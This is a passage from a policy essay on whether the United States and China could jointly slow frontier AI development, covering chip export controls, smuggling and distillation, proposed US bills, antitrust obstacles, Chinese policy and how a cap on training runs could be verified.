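| Share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| A quarter | 4 | 8 | 16 |
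| Half | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Three-quarters | 12 | 24 | 48 |

(The delays are in months.)

Nobody has measured k, but the order of releases in 2026 is a good sign that it is well above zero. FuneralAI concedes that Chinese models with scores near Fable 5's appeared only after Fable 5 did. The newsletter Interconnects describes one way this happens. Developers now train models in simulated work settings called environments. The leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If the leaders stopped buying, followers would eventually run out of discounted environments to buy.

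Followers could respond by paying the full cost of development, however, and Chinese companies can do original work. Moonshot, for example, redesigned Kimi K3's architecture to make training more efficient. The value of k probably also changes as the gap closes, because a follower who is nearly level has little left to copy. The final month or two of an American lead might therefore take longer to close than the formula suggests.

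A one-sided American slowdown could plausibly gain six months to a year. It could gain two years only if the American lead is close to Trump's estimate or if China gets most of its speed from copying.

### What the chip controls restrict

The other way for the United States to gain time is to slow China down. The Biden administration imposed the current chip controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The controls therefore cover the most advanced chipmaking machines as well as the chips.

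In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it running. Without this memory, a Chinese factory that can make a good processor still cannot make a good AI chip. The same rule also covered more machines and more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

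The Trump administration kept these rules when it dropped Biden's wider system of country tiers in May 2025. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning was meant to stop Huawei from finding customers in China or abroad.

In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls on one chip, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but it belongs to the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The administration has not been clear about how far this loosening goes. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States will restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff's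 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

### Renting what one may not buy

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them in a data centre that was in another country and owned by someone else. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the biggest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

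A rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 is aimed at this gap. It works as follows:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo.
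2. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports.
3. The limit covers linked data centres together, and access through a middleman counts. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that it can apply to chips already in place if the data centre takes on a Chinese customer later.
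4. A supplier must ask who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not give enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
5. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly.

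The rule took effect on 19 November and gave data centres that already served such customers 90 days to obtain a licence. The United Arab Emirates has its own version, which exempts companies Washington has approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

This is a licensing rule, not a ban. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule's strictness depends on how many they approve. The threshold also leaves room for serious work. At the computing speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 750 H100s would take about two months to match the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, and about five months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit at each of several sites that share no workload. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run experiments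 and serve customers.

The list of five countries favours American cloud companies. Malaysia went onto the list in the same month that the White House announced the country would receive American cloud services. A Malaysian firm now needs a licence to buy the chips, while an American firm can install them nearby and send the US government a monthly report.

### Smuggling and copying

Some chips reach China illegally. In 2025 the American think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The range is too wide for the middle figure to be reliable, but a number near it would rival Huawei's output for 2025. Nvidia's own dealings have come under suspicion. The Vanguard USA, relying on TechCrunch, reports that Huang resigned days before the November rule in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed,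 an Nvidia customer that the US government reportedly wanted to blacklist. The affair shows that Washington takes smuggling seriously, but not how many chips got through. One technical remedy is a chip that reports its own location.

Distillation needs no chips to cross a border, only a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, in order to copy its reasoning, coding and vision, as PJ Media recounts. (Anthropic and Moonshot compete, and PJ Media is a partisan American outlet, though its account of the accusation is specific.)

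If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used in pre-training, the first stage of training a leading model. Distillation on that scale cannot replace pre-training, but it could help considerably with post-training, where a modest number of well-chosen examples changes how a model behaves. Interconnects thinks that people who treat distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress have missed the importance of environments. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense, because American developers block most hacking requests, which leaves little to copy.

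Stopping distillation is difficult. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of work by the analysts RedMonk, explains that developers complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement because it is uncertain whether copyright covers a model. In late July the White House hinted at sanctions and at barring American companies from using Chinese models. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, soon signed a letter against restricting open models, and FuneralAI notes that Kimi K3 stayed legal. Many American businesses now depend on Chinese models.

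### Do the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that chip controls constrain Chinese developers is their great effort to get more from less hardware, which Hindustan Times reports is partly a result of the controls. Kimi K3, for example, consists of 896 specialised parts and uses only 16 at a time, which cuts the computing needed for each answer. Companies with plenty of chips also use such designs, but Chinese companies have had less choice. FuneralAI, which has no reason to favour Washington, lists American computing power among the reasons China should logically be unable to catch up.

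Huang argued against the controls in October 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero and that restrictions had pushed some developers onto Chinese technology, according to NDTV Profit's *US Needs ‘Finesse’ To Stay Ahead Of China, Nvidia Boss Says*. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers took over that market and gained customers they could not have won in open competition. Their profits pay for better chips, and engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's Ascend chips have less reason to return to Nvidia.

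Huang was not a neutral witness, because his company lost billions of dollars in sales. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2025 it was urging companies to avoid the one AI chip that Nvidia could still sell them, so it must value self-reliance for its own sake. The controls probably sped up the Chinese industry somewhat, but they did not create the ambition, and the limits on chipmaking machines and memory also hold the industry back.

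Measurements of the gap can't show whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. A steady gap is consistent with controls that work and with controls that do nothing. The earlier calculation suggests that if the controls keep China at a third of American compute when it would otherwise have two-thirds, they account for about four of the six months' lag. Pushing China down to a ninth would add another six months. The longer lead would be valuable to someone who wants to use it for safety work, but it would take much stricter enforcement, and the effect would fade as Chinese factories improved.

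### China's controls

China has export controls too. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025, after Washington extended its chip restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Beijing announced broad new controls on these metals. A Greek version of a Financial Times article, published by Euro2day, reports that this pushed the United States to seek a truce, and that the two governments then suspended their newest export restrictions for a year. The threat remains, and at the September 2026 summit American officials were still trying to get shipments back to what the White House called "appropriate levels", according to CBS News.

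On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet, and exempts technology that is already public. The controls would do little harm to the United States, because the Chinese models that American companies depend on are mainly ones anyone can download. The draft matters more for what it would require of the Chinese government. To license exports of advanced models, a ministry has to know which models are advanced and who has them, and it would need the same knowledge to enforce a limit on development.

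### A bargaining chip or a grievance

Loosening the chip controls could be the best concession Washington has to offer. China is short of advanced chips, and the United States can supply them in stages and stop if China breaks its word. Loosening the controls would also address one of Beijing's main complaints. The 2025 truce is a partial precedent, since each government suspended export restrictions in return for the other doing the same.

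Chip controls are hard to use as leverage for two reasons. First, a restriction works as leverage only if the other side believes that good behaviour will end it. American officials mostly present the controls as permanent protection for the American lead, and Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wants them tighter. If Beijing expects to go without the chips whatever it agrees to, it has no reason to make concessions to get them. Second, Washington has already allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, when it might have offered them in exchange for a limit.

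American efforts to cut off China's chip supply also make China suspicious of American proposals to slow down AI development, and many Chinese officials treat the two as a single policy of containment. The controls give China a reason to hide how much compute it has, which an agreement would need it to reveal.

Without the chip controls, China would be closer to level with the United States, and the United States needs a lead to slow down alone. But its lead is short, so a one-sided slowdown would have to be short too. For a joint slowdown, the controls are more useful as a concession. They are also becoming less useful for that purpose, because every year of Chinese investment makes American chips less necessary. If Washington ever means to trade the controls away, it would be better to do so soon, in exchange for terms that inspectors can check.

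### What China is racing for

Much of this assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. The government's published plans are mainly about something else. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should use AI, including the spread of AI agents and smart devices to more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't set a date for AGI. The money that RedMonk identifies behind open-weight developers, a state fund of about $8 billion, is close to one per cent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone. (Chinese companies also spend their own money, so this understates the total by a wide margin.)

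Chinese models have mostly competed on price, which fits a strategy of getting them widely used. According to Hindustan Times, an average test task costs $0.04 on DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Fable. In June 2026, use of American models on OpenRouter rose by two-thirds, while use of Chinese models tripled.

Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his was superintelligence. The Decoder notes that Chinese developers say their own models already speed up their research, as OpenAI and Anthropic say of theirs. Kimi K3 was also very large, a departure from small, cheap models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that it came out ten weeks after Amodei said China was six to twelve months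 behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities.

The chip shortage makes China's intentions hard to judge. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked compute would also promote efficient models and wide use, at least until its factories caught up. American observers therefore cannot infer much from China's lack of enormous data centres. They could learn more from how Chinese developers used a sudden supply of good chips. Using most of them to serve customers would support the view that Beijing cares more about wide use than about superintelligence, while putting most of them into one or two giant training runs would be strong evidence against that view.

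On present evidence, the Chinese state wants AI used throughout the economy, and a few companies want to reach the frontier with its approval. This makes the prospects for a slowdown somewhat better, because a limit on the very largest training runs would barely interfere with Beijing's stated goals, provided it could keep spreading existing models. But Beijing could quickly move from approving these companies' efforts to launching a national project if Chinese leaders came to believe Washington was about to gain a decisive advantage, as American officials regularly tell them it is.

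## Why neither government has accepted a slowdown

Trump refused a slowdown outright in September 2026. The Chinese government attacked the American proposal but never said whether China would slow down. Much of the coverage did not distinguish this from a refusal.

### The answers of September 2026

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump told a reporter at his golf resort in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but named none, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. In the full post, which appears in Townhall's *President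 Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), he also claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". That is an argument against new laws, and it leaves Trump free to stop a company when he chooses.

On 26 September, as Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News reported that he also said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

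China's official answer came on 14 September from Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson. In Xinhua's English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo says that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" serve no one's interest, and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Amodei had asked for both slower development and tighter chip controls on China in the same essay, and Guo did not say which he objected to. The word "development" suggests that Beijing would rather not slow down, but China could agree to a limit next year without contradicting the statement.

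The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from *Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily. The commentary bases the charge on the measures Amodei proposed to protect the American lead, and it also lists "technological runaway" among the dangers facing all of humanity. Party newspapers are a good guide to what officials are happy to have said, but they do not commit the government. Alberto nevertheless attributes "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) cites the Global Times in attributing another harsh line to the commerce ministry, but the newspaper's own follow-up the same evening quotes only Guo.

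In August, all the G20 countries, including the United States and China, accepted the non-binding American "Carolina Principles". Under the principles, governments should avoid creating new AI regulators and reserve new rules for harms that are both novel and demonstrated. Loss of control over a future model is not yet a demonstrated harm, so the principles tend to discourage early action on it.

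### Money and the fear of China

American share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because slower development would reduce demand for chips and data centres, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). The largest cloud companies have also borrowed heavily, issuing more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. The article reports that investors charge AI-linked borrowers about 0.37 percentage points more than other sound companies. On $350 billion, that is about $1.3 billion a year, a small sum compared with what these firms spend on infrastructure. Lenders are not yet alarmed, but they expect to be repaid from sales of models that do not exist yet, and a slowdown would delay those sales.

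Stock market listings create pressure both for and against a slowdown. A company about to sell shares wants to show fast growth, yet Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing until at least 2027. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, resisted the call for pacing. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers and has little to gain from a slowdown. Meta is behind the leading developers, and a slowdown would tend to keep it there.

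Huang's influence has since collapsed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties attacked him at hearings in December over Nvidia chips diverted to China through Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about the diversion.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, responded differently from the president. He told Altman and Amodei that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, they should "go ahead" and slow down, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that he suspected they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a single company may slow down whenever it likes, but he ignores the reason it doesn't, which is that its rivals would carry on.

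Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave the usual reason for not regulating AI companies when he said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead, as La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reported in Spanish. American companies have encouraged this fear for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Zuckerberg told senators that American firms would fall behind Chinese ones if facial recognition were restricted. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

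The fear can be sincere even when it is useful to the people who express it. It also makes ordinary contact with China look suspicious. Allies of the tech industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's existential risks with two Chinese scholars in April 2026, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

### Voters and data centres

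Most Americans want more regulation. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65 per cent of respondents and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI (Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, three-quarters said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. A Transformer poll published in December found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

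Americans feel most strongly about data centres. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a Common Dreams opinion article hostile to the industry, cites a Gallup finding that 71 per cent oppose having one built locally. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But people object because of electricity bills, water use and lost farmland, and a senator could satisfy them by moving the building or making its owner pay for the power. Having fewer data centres also would not slow frontier AI development much. If American developers had a fifth less compute than planned, and effective compute still grew ninefold a year, they would fall behind schedule by log 1.25 / log 9 years, or about five weeks, while China would not slow down at all.

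The Democrats won the November midterms and will control Congress from January 2027, which means more hearings and subpoenas. Trump can still veto any law they pass, and they would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him. Some Republicans are looking for a way to join them. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, for example, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

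### The bills in Congress

Each of the three main proposals to regulate frontier models would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, Democrat | Schiff, Democrat | Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
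| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before any advanced model's release | Binding safety standards, with testing before internal use as well as release |
| Limits on pace | None | None directly | Regulator may cap the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development |

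Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill came from a larger draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes as the most contested part of the package. Trahan has since dropped that idea, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

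Hashim and colleagues point out that MONITOR's licences would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Officials already delay releases when a model worries them. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know the grounds on which officials can do this.

Only the SAFE AI Act deals with pace. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and set how much human oversight its research must keep, which would be enough to forbid fully automated AI research. The act's weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown more than 20-fold by then.

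Celeste Maloy's support makes this the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party. In the joint statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says she supports it because companies should show they have "done their homework", outsiders should check that work, and Utah should keep room for its own safeguards. She does not mention a slowdown, so Republican support for the clause on pace is untested.

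Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. They announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it later that month. They define superintelligence as a system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or one able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. Matching humans is a much lower standard than the word usually implies, and it is roughly what the leading companies say they are trying to build. The ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so Johnson's objection applies to it more than to any of the other bills.

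None of these proposals is law, and any not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

Anthropic's lobbying has not matched its chief executive's essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even have made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are today. Amodei's five principles of 30 November are much more demanding than the draft. The criticism may have changed the company's mind, but a lawmaker might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would fight for the principles or the draft bill.

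### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Schiff told a conference in October that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. American antitrust law is an obstacle to the obvious solution, which is for AI companies to slow down together.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic may hold back a model for six weeks on its own, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise one another to hold back their models, they are jointly limiting what customers can buy, and courts are very suspicious of that. A good motive is a poor defence, as a society of engineers learned in 1978 when it told the Supreme Court that bidding for contracts on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that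 Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not overrule that choice because it thought competition dangerous. An even closer precedent dates from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to go slow on pollution controls. That delay harmed the public, whereas an AI slowdown is supposed to protect it, but the companies would have to persuade a judge of the difference.

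There are legal ways round this. Rivals may jointly ask the government to impose a limit on them. A law that makes every company wait 60 days requires no agreement between them, which is a strong reason to prefer Amodei's legislative plan to a pact. The president can also approve voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, which gives the companies a defence in court. A private assurance from the Justice Department would protect them much less, because states and customers can also sue.

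Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a private agreement among the companies, but only a minor one to a government rule. This gives the companies a genuine reason to want Washington's help, and Trump could remove much of the obstacle.

### Growth and suspicion in Beijing

China's leaders have promised growth. From 2023 to 2025 the government aimed for about 5 per cent a year, and Xi has said the economy could double in size between 2020 and 2035, which takes 4.7 per cent a year. The working-age population is shrinking, so most of that growth has to come from productivity, and the AI Plus plan is one of the main hopes for raising it. Because the plan aims to spread AI through the economy, the growth targets explain why Beijing would refuse a limit on using AI much better than they explain why it would refuse a limit on the largest training runs.

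China's suspicion of American motives is the bigger obstacle, and American actions have added to it. In the days before Amodei's essay, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Beijing answered that everyone in the industry distils and that Washington wants a monopoly. The Foreign Ministry had already accused the United States of "technological coercion" in April, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treated an American think tank's report discussing such strikes as a sign of where Washington was heading. A Chinese official who proposed cooperating on a slowdown would first have to explain these American actions to colleagues.

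Chinese commentators tend to see the call for a slowdown and Trump's refusal as one policy. In a Global Times report that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." He is largely right about the companies' hopes for China, but wrong about Anthropic's six-week delay.

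### Party control and the Chinese safety debate

China's government is far more willing than Washington to tell its AI companies what to do. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and keep output in line with "core socialist values". Technical guidance from 2024 told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to ensure that models decline at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions they should not answer. China thus already requires approval before release, which Schiff is still asking Congress for.

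China's AI rules deal mainly with a model's output to the public. They exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory may train any model and use it in its own research, where recursive self-improvement would happen. Extending the system to cover training would require new rules and better technical tests, but no new principle, because the state's right to stop a company is already accepted in China.

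Chinese officials have discussed the risk of losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a state standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the risk that an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks and asked for early-warning and emergency systems. More recently, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Chen began with threats to the party's hold on society, which probably worry the leadership most. That need not prevent a limit on training, since a party so concerned with control has strong reason to dislike an AI that nobody controls. However, Vesti.bg also reports that Beijing treats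 domestic regulation as separate from international competition and does not want outsiders to limit its development.

Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits. Andrew Yao, who won computer science's Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Bengio and Hinton in Beijing in March 2024 to call for red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Xue Lan, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance, and the AI researcher Yi Zeng were the two scholars on Sanders's panel. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how Chinese websites reprinted a commentary on that event that dwelt on existential risk and on a treaty like those of the Cold War. Censors remove what the party objects to, so they evidently did not mind people reading about a treaty. It is much harder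 to tell how far such advisers persuade the leadership, which voters cannot replace through elections.

### Would a slowdown freeze American superiority?

Xin Qiang of Fudan University makes the case most clearly in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), where he says AI governance should not become a tool "to lock in existing technological advantages". That criticism is correct about Amodei's plan, which gives China no way out of second place.

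Whether a joint limit would freeze China in second place depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China makes 1.2 months of progress for every American month. The gap closes by 0.2 months each month, so China draws level in 30 months. If both sides halve their speed, it takes 60 months. Beijing could fairly call that a freeze, because it would reach parity two and a half years later. If China is not catching up, the same speed limit would not make it lose ground, because it would have stayed behind anyway. A ceiling at the current American level would let China draw level in five months at its original pace of 1.2 months of progress per month.

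Beijing's objection to Amodei's plan is a reason to ask for a ceiling, or for chips in exchange for limiting the pace of AI development, but China has asked for neither. Either its officials have not worked through the options, or they do not yet want any limit and find the plan easy to attack.

### Would China cheat?

Johnson's objection to a moratorium, that "China will overlap us", applies only if China does not slow down too. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was China not slowing down. Sceptics of a joint slowdown argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat.

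Distillation and chip smuggling are weaker evidence that China would break an agreement than they look. They show companies breaking an American firm's terms of service and American export law, which Beijing never promised to uphold. Two cases in which China did make a promise are more useful. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, but the agreement had no inspectors. Security firms saw Chinese intrusions fall, yet by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its word. China had also promised to stop making the gas CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFC-11 in the air, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down and emissions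 fell.

The record suggests that China might well cheat on an AI limit if nobody could check compliance, but would probably correct a breach if others could prove it. Much the same may be true of the United States, whose president has boasted that he will not slow down. The risk of cheating is therefore a reason to require inspections. Trump's objection to opening up to a rival is harder to resolve, because inspectors would need access to American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

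### What might change their minds

Washington has moved fast when it saw a specific threat to national security. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company, which had no practical way to check its users' nationality, took both models offline for everyone (Wang and Zhang 2026, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, in the state-run China Daily). Although the administration opposes regulation, its order halted two frontier products without a new law.

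The Hugging Face attack had a slower effect. A week after the news broke, a columnist complained in the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were treating it as a "giant oopsie". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, and on 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. The accord now has deadlines for the companies to hire outside auditors (31 December) and to have minimum standards for their internal controls (31 January 2027), according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In December, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades, and nobody in the administration proposed slowing the models down. So far, each scare has led to more checking or faster repairs.

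Beijing has shown that it will hold back an industry for the sake of control. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public two days before what would have been the largest listing in history. A scandal can also lead to a binding limit in China. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had created gene-edited babies, a court jailed him and the legislature made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. But these decisions concerned China's own companies and scientists and gave no foreign rival an advantage.

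An AI accident might prompt both governments to act, though perhaps not to slow development. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to negotiate a treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents. No treaty limited the building of reactors, although Italy and a few other countries gave up nuclear power on their own. If governments responded to an AI disaster in the same way, they would first improve incident reporting, which Washington and Beijing had already begun to discuss in 2026.

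A disaster could also make agreement harder. If AI agents from an American laboratory shut down Chinese banks, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and it would have little reason to trust American assurances after years of talk about winning the AI race. An accident would make the best case for a limit if it hurt both countries and investigators could show that nobody had ordered it. Even then, the two governments would need an agreement ready to sign, because public alarm fades before diplomats can draft one.

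## How compliance could be checked

A narrow limit on the very largest AI training runs would be much easier to check than a broad limit on AI, and some of the methods are ready to use. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who told frightened AI companies to slow down by themselves, argues that nobody could hold China to an agreement. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." He is right about a broad limit, which no existing system could verify.

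### What an inspector must establish

Most plans for checking limits on AI start from the chips, which are expensive, physical and hard to make. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the scheme that later work builds on. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors see how those weights were produced. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

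Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that work keep to the agreed rules?
3. Did any known data centre do a large job that nobody declared?
4. Does anyone have a large stock of chips that inspectors do not know about?

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 per cent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the government would hide a data centre, and the chance of catching it would be about 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for months, because policing smaller projects could intrude on ordinary businesses and personal computers.

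### The size of a forbidden run

Suppose that the two governments ban any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its maximum, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. (MIRI's draft treaty assumes something close to the maximum, so a run of a given size takes less time in its calculations.) The forbidden run would take

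10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 2,900 chips for 100 days, or about 800 chips for a year. The 2,900 chips would cost roughly $87 million and draw about three megawatts, which is little for a government or a large company.

Better algorithms shrink the figure every year. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the estimate that MIRI uses, matching today's 10²⁵ model within 100 days will take about 970 chips in a year's time, 320 in two years and 110 in three. The size of the problem therefore depends on where the limit starts and how long it has to last:

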